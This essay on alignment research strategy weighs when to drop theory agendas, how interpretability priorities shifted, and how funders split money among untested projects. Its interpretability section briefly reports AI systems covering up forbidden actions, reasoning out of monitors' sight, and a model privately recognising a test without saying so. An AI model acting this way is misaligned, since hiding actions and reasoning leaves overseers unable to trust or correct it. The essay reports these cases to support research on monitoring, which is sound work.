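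The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They argue that many researchers already prefer such work because they enjoy it, so the next researcher should probably move towards practical problems. In their experience, people more often persist too long than stop too early. They add that a researcher can stay with a hard problem while trying each approach only briefly.

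The DeepMind team acknowledges that another successful team, Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, works differently. Lindsey's group follows its curiosity about a model's odd behaviour and mostly uses measurable tasks at the end, to check its findings. The DeepMind team thinks the group can justify the extra freedom, but doubts that many readers can. A theorist with a long record of finding good problems could make a similar case for a looser rule. But most researchers would like to think they are the exception, so somebody else should decide who qualifies for one.

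### Sound but too late

An agenda may be sound and still not worth pursuing, if its results will arrive after the systems they concern. Suppose one agenda has a 50% chance of being sound and needs ten years, while another has a 20% chance and needs two. Suppose also that there is a 15% chance that superintelligence is still more than ten years away, and a 70% chance that it is more than two years away. If a sound agenda always finishes on schedule, the chances of a useful result in time are

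0.50 × 0.15 = 7.5% for the slower agenda

0.20 × 0.70 = 14% for the faster one

The slower agenda is the worse choice despite its better ideas, but this would change if half of it were useful on its own. A group with little time should therefore say how useful its work would be if it had to stop in two years. A complete theory of a network's behaviour may be useless until it is finished, while a collection of partial methods for detecting deception could help from the first year.

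Leaders can also say that time ran out to avoid saying whether the ideas were any good. One check is to ask whether the group would resume the work if governments halted AI development for twenty years. If not, the agenda has a problem besides the deadline, and people considering similar work would benefit from knowing what it is.

### How Anthropic's interpretability team reshaped its agenda

Interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, once raised hopes of fully explaining AI systems in time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recent advances might let researchers understand these systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. He compared the aim to a highly precise MRI scan of a model.

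The company's interpretability team described a different plan in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026). The team had mainly worked on a long-term agenda to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking a network into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the preceding year it had shifted towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It dropped full understanding as its main focus, but kept the wider goal of learning what goes on inside models, along with some basic science about how they think and how their training generalises.

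Most of the evidence Lindsey cites concerns a growing need to understand reasoning that models don't write down. Developers often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

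None of this shows that full understanding is impossible. These developments would be a good reason to change priorities even if the old agenda were sound, much as a doctor might leave a promising research project during an epidemic. But Lindsey also gives the technical reason that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into ordinary text is proving tractable.

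One example of such translation is the natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It consists of two copies of a language model. The first turns a piece of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activity. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output.

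This training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. In one test, AI agents were also better at finding the fault in a deliberately misaligned model when they had these descriptions. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Even so, this work involves more testing on real systems than the old agenda required.

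The DeepMind team had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, saying that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. The two teams work at competing companies, but their conclusions are not fully independent. Lindsey had commented on drafts of the DeepMind post, and its writers list him among those who influenced them. A funder should therefore give the second announcement less weight than a fully independent one.

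Some researchers think the difficulty of fully understanding a network was a misunderstanding. It looked so hard partly because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. If so, researchers have to separate these concepts before they can study the network, and sparse autoencoders were meant to do that.

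Cammarata offers a rival explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, and now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. It was the only circuit of its kind that they published or that he ever saw. He retrained an early image model with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, almost none of the original model's neurons were easy to interpret, but at least 99% of the new version's were. He estimates that in one modern language model, about 90% of the neuron responses he examined have one main function and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

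This is a good example of a rival that explains the same facts and predicts more, since superposition gives no reason to expect such a large change without extra neurons. It should also make people cautious about rivals, because Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis and the percentages depend on what he counts as one job. Knowing what most neurons respond to is also not enough to know how they produce a decision.

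*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers some practical support. It found that individual neurons usually detect harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons can also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

If Cammarata is right, interpretability teams stopped trying to fully understand models just as doing so was becoming easier. Unlike a team that had disbanded, Anthropic's team could easily return to that goal, because its researchers still study the insides of models every day.

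### What AI mathematics changes

Theory-first groups could once explain the lack of a crucial proof by saying it was very hard, but that explanation became much weaker in 2026 as AI systems got better at proving theorems. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) describes a February test in which eleven mathematicians posted ten problems from their own research, with answers they had not yet published. A Google DeepMind system solved six. Avigad concluded that AI would soon prove theorems better than people can, and later that year AI systems solved major open problems. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mathematician writes that academics are alarmed by daily news of amateurs getting career-defining theorems just by asking a model.

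A group that is stuck because it lacks a proof may therefore not be stuck for long, but one that lacks the right definitions, as agent foundations does, could stay stuck.

Another participant in that discussion argued that many problems in agent foundations are either ill-defined or intractable. His example of an ill-defined problem is counterlogicals, or claims about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. No such situation exists to examine, so people have to decide by philosophical argument what properties a good theory of counterlogicals should have. As an example of an intractable problem, he said that general claims about computer programs tend to be hard to prove because programs are so varied. Better AI might help with some of these problems, but it can't find a general method for those that have none.

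A group can find out without much effort whether its difficulty is a missing proof or unclear definitions. It should try to state the theorem it needs to make progress in a form that proof-checking software accepts, then give it to the best available AI system for a month. A proof would remove the obstacle. A counterexample would be just as useful, since it could save years of work on a false claim. If the system finds neither, the group might look for a weaker theorem that would still serve its purpose. If the group can't state the theorem, its problem is with definitions, and it shouldn't tell funders that it is waiting for a proof.

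People may have to do a lot of work before a machine can finish a formal proof. Maryna Viazovska had proved that a particular arrangement is the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Volunteers spent almost two years preparing a version of her proof that a computer could check, including a detailed plan of the argument, before the company Math Inc. used its AI system to complete it. According to Avigad, the finished formal proof was "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody had doubted the theorem. The volunteers wanted to understand the proof better and build tools for later work.

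AI could eventually help with definitions too. Avigad thinks it is moving towards the insights and generalisations that mathematicians take pride in, but evidence from other kinds of research suggests it still falls short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work.

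These are serious faults in anyone looking for a definition, who has to discard many plausible attempts and recognise a better one when somebody else suggests it. The evidence is indirect, however, because the tasks came from Epoch's ordinary work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models are also improving quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% in October. Claude Fable 5.1 was one of them, and its successor scored about 82% in November.

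Faster proofs can also make a lack of results stronger evidence against an agenda. The slow agenda had a 7% yearly chance of a testable result if it was sound and a 5% chance if it was unsound, so five empty years would lower the probability that it is sound only from 20% to 18%. If AI raises the sound agenda's chance to 30% and the unsound agenda's stays at 5%, five empty years would lower that probability from 20% to 5%. A group that gets access to much better AI should therefore revise its forecast and bring its deadlines forward.

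But AI can prove theorems for unsound agendas as well. Suppose that with AI's help a sound agenda has a 90% chance of producing a new theorem each year, and an unsound one has an 85% chance. A year with a new theorem would then raise the probability that the agenda is sound from 20% to only 21%. Forecasts and stopping rules written before 2026 may count theorems, because theorems used to be hard to get. Groups that still use such rules should instead look for results that AI has not made easy to get, such as a theorem that no longer needs an assumption known to be false of real networks, or a correct prediction about a trained model.

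## How should funders divide money among untested agendas?

A researcher deciding whether to leave an agenda has only one career, and she usually loses some impact when she moves far from her earlier work. A funder can back several agendas at once, hire people already trained in the alternative, and compare applicants who each know mainly their own project. So a funder may be right to pay for work that it would advise most researchers not to join.

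### Why the fourth researcher should work on something else

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. Each has a better chance of success using X-ray pictures than building models by guesswork, so they all sensibly choose X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure. A few of them should have built models, despite the smaller chance of success.

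Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory anyway, and it was later accepted. Kitcher thinks their persistence benefited geology, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

The argument depends on each additional researcher helping less than the one before. Suppose agenda A has a success chance of 0.5(1 − 0.7ⁿ) when *n* researchers work on it, and agenda B has a chance of 0.2(1 − 0.7ⁿ). A's chance then stays below 50% and B's below 20% however many researchers join, and each new researcher closes 30% of the remaining gap to that limit. Suppose also that success in either agenda is equally valuable, and that the values add if both succeed.

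| Researcher | Adds on A | Adds on B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.150 | 0.060 |
| Second | 0.105 | 0.042 |
| Third | 0.074 | 0.029 |
| Fourth | 0.051 | 0.021 |
| Fifth | 0.036 | 0.014 |

The first three researchers should join A. A fourth would add 0.051 expected successes on A but 0.060 as the first person on B, so she should join B. With ten researchers, the best split is six on A and four on B, which gives 0.593 expected successes, compared with 0.486 if all ten joined A. All ten should still consider A more likely to succeed, including the four working on B.

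For curves of this shape, Kitcher's formula for the best number on A, out of *N* researchers, is

n = N/2 + ln(p_A/p_B) / 2k

where p_A and p_B are the two ceilings and *k* measures how quickly extra people help (about 0.357 here). The formula gives 3.3 for four researchers and 6.3 for ten. For a hundred it gives 51.3, which is almost an even split between a good agenda and a much worse one. This is hard to believe, and it follows from assuming that the twentieth person on A adds almost nothing. A funder should take the direction of the argument seriously but not the exact shares.

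### When splitting the money is a mistake

The argument is weak if B's chances are close to zero. If B's ceiling is 2% instead of 20%, the first person on B adds only 0.006 to the chance of success, and nobody should join B until ten people are working on A.

B may also need a minimum team. Suppose it has no chance with fewer than three people and follows the same curve with three or more. A fourth researcher working alone on B would then add nothing. But with six researchers, three on each agenda give 0.460 expected successes, compared with 0.441 for six on A. No researcher gains by moving to B alone, so somebody has to move three people together. Kitcher gives this role to laboratory directors who take their students with them, and a funder can do it with one grant.

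Correlation between the agendas doesn't change the expected total as long as both successes are worth having. But in alignment one good method might be enough, and then a second success adds little. In that case, if the agendas succeed or fail independently, the first person on B adds only 0.040 once three people are on A, so the fourth person should go to A and the fifth to B.

Now suppose both agendas depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, A will succeed given enough people, and B has a 40% chance of succeeding. Each extra person on A then removes 30% of the remaining chance of failure, while the first person on B removes only 12%, so nobody should join B, however large the field gets. Two agendas with different names and mathematics are therefore a poor hedge if both assume, say, that researchers will be able to read a trained network's goals from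 its weights. Before funding a second agenda, a funder should ask its researchers what discovery would make both agendas fail.

### Leaving it to ambition

Kitcher also asked whether selfish scientists would divide themselves sensibly without a funder. Suppose that each agenda carries a prize and that, if it succeeds, everybody working on it is equally likely to win. In the example, the first seven researchers would still choose A. The eighth would have a 5.9% chance of a prize there and a 6% chance alone on B, so he would choose B. Of ten such researchers, nine would end up on A and one on B, for 0.540 expected successes, which is about halfway between the results of everybody joining A and the best split.

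Scientists compete mostly for credit, and nearly all of it goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Michael Strevens built on Kitcher's work to defend this priority rule as an efficient way to divide labour, as Romero (2017) recounts in *Novelty vs. Replicability*. A second discovery of the same fact is worth little to society and earns little credit, so scientists have a reason to avoid a programme that will probably come second. Romero objects that this defence assumes published findings are sound. The rule discourages scientists from checking them, because a replication earns almost no credit.

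Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg have a more general complaint about Kitcher's and Strevens's models. They found that slightly weaker assumptions change the results, as Weisberg describes on his project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*. In their own approach, scientists don't know in advance how promising each line of research is and have to learn by exploring.

Kitcher assumes in passing that everybody can recognise a correct answer when somebody finds it. For theory-first agendas, this is the most doubtful assumption. If they can't, no one knows who should get the prize, and credit may go to the most eminent or persuasive group instead. Funders then can't rely on ambition to spread people across agendas, so they have to do it deliberately.

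### Open Philanthropy and MIRI

Funders can only estimate the success curve of a real agenda. In 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) tried to judge MIRI's prospects and published an unusually frank account of the attempt.

MIRI picked five of its best recent papers and results, all on agent foundations. Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers, including Christiano and Amodei, and eight outside academics to review the work. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and staff and advisers then met for a day. They judged most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and compared the total output with what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

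MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they didn't have time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were almost no evidence about progress. The advisers' judgement of relevance is harder to dismiss. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, every leading system is built on deep learning. Funders can consider in which futures anyone would use a proof even if they can't follow it.

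Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It still gave something partly because its doubts about the work might be wrong, since few people were qualified to assess it. Other funders were also unlikely to pay for the work, and Open Philanthropy wanted more variety in how the field thought about the problem. Kitcher gives a similar reason for putting someone on B.

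One of the five results was an early version of logical induction. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so it had received no outside review. In 2017 a leading machine learning researcher reviewed it very favourably, and Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of that review. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that the research was valuable, based on the balance of its advisers' views.

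One expert's enthusiasm is weak evidence if a funder has asked many experts. Suppose nine experts read a mediocre result and each independently has a 10% chance of loving it. There is then a 1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61% chance that at least one of them will. But averaging lukewarm opinions is a poor way to judge a long shot, since most experts should expect it to fail. Open Philanthropy's conclusion was suitably modest. It had become more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

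Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI kept growing. In 2019 MIRI received another grant, which Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists as $2.65 million over two years. In 2020 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $7.7 million over two years, though it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and let a committee's combined judgement set the amount. According to MIRI (2020), this grant and the rest of the 2019 grant covered roughly 60% of its predicted budget. MIRI had reported disappointing concrete results four months earlier, and by the end of 2020 its leaders had largely given up on their newer programme.

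The 2020 grant could still have been reasonable, since a funder whose total budget is growing can put more into a long shot. But in 2016 Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. It also said that new positive impact "along some other dimension" might be enough for renewal. Almost any active organisation can meet that condition, so the warning put little pressure on the funder or the grantee.

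### The money of 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. More governments and companies joined, bringing the total to £27 million by February 2026. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and dividing the total by 60 gives an average of about £450,000.

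UK AISI's *How to apply* required proposals to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and teams to look likely to deliver. None of these five criteria made applicants say what result would count against the project's main idea. Projects could last from six months to two years, with one year as the default. That timescale suits work on a well-defined theorem much better than an agenda like Hebb's.

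The programme brought in people already trained in other approaches, including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. They can keep their methods and change only the problem, so they should lose less than someone who has to learn a new field. But UK AISI had promised a second round for the summer, and by August it had changed this in *The Alignment Project* to "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". Several people who ran the fund had left in June to start Resolution, which may or may not be the reason.

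Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to a single organisation, Resolution, which is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it their "biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as quoted in Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. By comparison, Open Philanthropy gave ARC $1.25 million in 2022 for two years of support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*.

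Funding Resolution would spread a funder's risk less than funding the same number of separately led projects. Resolution plans to give several research directors wide freedom over their own areas, but all of them report to Irving, and all their areas depend on AI being able to speed up theory, so their projects are more likely to fail together. Putting complementary projects in one building still has a good reason behind it, because Resolution argues that groups which swap ideas only every six months would manage very few exchanges before superintelligence arrives. Resolution also concedes that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may be hiring the same people other new groups need. Kitcher's calculations assume a fixed workforce, and in the short run more money mostly moves existing researchers between groups.

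Companies that build AI also pay for outside theory. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* justifies this partly by the need for "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work". Other theory groups have started since, including RESI in August and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that Tsimerman's institute will bypass academic peer review to publish faster. The institute's funders will therefore have to arrange any independent checking themselves.

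### Paying in stages

A staged grant pays for the first part of the work, then pays for the rest if that part goes well. Suppose an agenda costs $1 million a year for five years and has a 20% chance of being sound. A funder with $50 million can pay for ten such agendas in full, and on average two of them will be sound.

Now suppose she tests each agenda after two years and pays for the last three only if it passes. Sound agendas pass 60% of the time and unsound ones 10%. The average agenda then costs $2.6 million, so she can start 19. Nearly four of these are sound, and about 2.3 of those pass and get all five years of funding.

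This is a small gain, and it disappears if the test is poor. If only 40% of sound agendas pass, she completes about 1.6 sound agendas, which is fewer than she would without testing. The two approaches give the same result when about half of the sound agendas pass. To test, she also needs 19 agendas worth starting and people to work on them, which a small field may not have.

The Alignment Project takes staging much further. UK AISI pays teams monthly, after they have done the work and reported their progress against milestones. That protects public money from a team that does nothing. But most first-round projects are still running or have only just finished, so it is too early to tell whether the milestones improved the research. A theorist who has to report every month also has a reason to promise only what she already knows how to do. The conditions on Resolution's grant have the opposite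 problem, because Coefficient can't use them to tell whether any of the research bets is failing. For theory, a single stopping rule tied to a result and agreed with the funder at the start would probably work better than either approach.

### Reviewers who have nothing to lose

The people who understand an agenda best have often worked on it. In 2016, Christiano had thought about MIRI's questions for longer than Open Philanthropy's other advisers, and he was also the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy couldn't tell how much of his optimism came from deeper understanding. He might also have collaborated on MIRI's older work, which was one reason Open Philanthropy reviewed only recent papers.

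At UK AISI, a research sponsor spends four weeks helping each shortlisted applicant improve their proposal, then a separate panel assesses it. Separating the roles makes sense because sponsors who have worked on a proposal will probably want it to succeed, but it doesn't help if everyone on the panel shares the sponsor's assumptions.

The MIRI case suggests two improvements, though it is only one case. Reviewers need enough time to question the group, or a bad review may show only that they were rushed. Before reading the work, they should also write down what a strong result would look like. If MIRI and its reviewers had agreed on this in advance, MIRI could not have predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed regardless of its results.

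### Paying people to prove an agenda wrong

Romero's point about replication applies even more strongly to a small theoretical field, where a researcher who refutes a colleague gets little credit and may lose a friend. Funders can pay researchers to check each other's work, which the credit system neglects.

Two episodes suggest that paying people to look for flaws in an agenda can be worthwhile. OpenAI paid Barnes to run debates between people, and she found the problem of obfuscated arguments. ARC supported Matolcsi while he wrote about the obstacles to its plan, and Christiano's later answers made the plan more specific and easier to test. Neither episode shows how often such payments would find a serious flaw, and both organisations had chosen to invite the criticism.

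Contests usually reward proposed solutions rather than refutations. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards — Shutdown Problem Contest* records that Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 towards a contest in which participants submitted ideas for designing AI that doesn't resist being switched off. With a refutation prize, a funder would instead name one of an existing agenda's most doubtful assumptions and pay for a counterexample. AI systems that search for counterexamples have made such attempts much cheaper. If the agenda's claims are too vague for anyone to write the prize's terms, the funder has learned something important without paying anyone.

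### Keeping an idea alive, and helping people leave

A maintenance grant pays one or two people to keep a usable record of an agenda's problems, definitions and failures after the main funding ends. In Kitcher's model, this is the cheapest useful way to fund an agenda, because the first person to work on it adds more than anyone who joins later. The grant is useless if the agenda needs a full team to make any progress.

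In 2024, MIRI's leaders lost hope that agent foundations would produce results in time, and they let the team go. Its members planned to work separately, and some of them came together again at Resolution about two years later. A modest grant might have kept the group going in the meantime.

Small early grants can succeed. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a students' side project that later became MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers. It says many of the funder's most important grantees did not look important at first. But funders are more likely to recall their successes, and we would need to know how many similar grants failed to judge the policy. MATS also trains people, so it could show results much sooner than a theory could.

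Transition grants pay researchers while they learn something new. In the earlier example of a researcher weighing two agendas, halving what she would lose by switching was enough to make leaving the better choice. Open Philanthropy once gave MIRI $150,000 for a retraining programme, but its purpose was to bring people into AI safety (Longterm Wiki, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*). Funders should pay transition grants directly to the researcher, because if the money passes through her employer, she has to ask for help from the people she is thinking of leaving.

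A funder that doubts an agenda could end its main grant and offer researchers either a small grant to continue the work or a grant to support them while they move to something else. Those who believe in the work most could then stay on at low cost to the funder, and the others could afford to leave.

### The danger of asking for tests too early

A theorist who needs a result by the end of a one-year grant can nearly always find an experiment to run. The easiest is usually a small demonstration that would succeed whether or not the theory is right. Running it takes time away from the theory, and it may mislead the funder into thinking the agenda has passed a test.

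Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant conditions carried this risk. MIRI had recently announced a second agenda closer to ordinary machine learning, and impressive results from it could have secured the next grant. Yet Open Philanthropy suspected that MIRI might have less of an advantage in that kind of work. A group in this position may get more funding by becoming a mediocre machine learning lab than by continuing the work it is unusually well suited to.

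Resolution has a related worry about AI companies. It thinks their safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, because urgent problems with current systems draw people away from longer-term ones. It expects to face the same pressure. This is the opinion of an organisation that competes with those companies for staff. Measuring the effect would require a record of what theorists had planned to do before their funders asked for experiments.

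ARC's history is another reason for patience. ARC had no benchmark for its theory when it received its 2022 grant, and it didn't settle on one, competing with sampling, until around 2025. If a funder had demanded an experiment in 2023, ARC might have produced one, but it probably wouldn't have tested the theory against sampling.

Funders can ask for relevance to real models without asking for immediate experiments. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists questions for theorists, including how quickly models forget safety constraints when developers train them further, and whether anyone can prove an upper limit on that rate. The answer would be a theorem, but an experiment on a real model could contradict it. UK AISI also wants guarantees about agents that could run on existing hardware, rather than idealised reasoners that no computer could run.

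Some agendas are too young for even this. Their researchers could instead explain in writing why they can't yet test the central claim and what they would need to do so. If a group does propose an experiment, the funder should ask a critic of the agenda how likely it is to succeed if the theory is wrong. If the critic thinks it would succeed anyway, the funder should tell the group to skip the experiment and go back to the theory.
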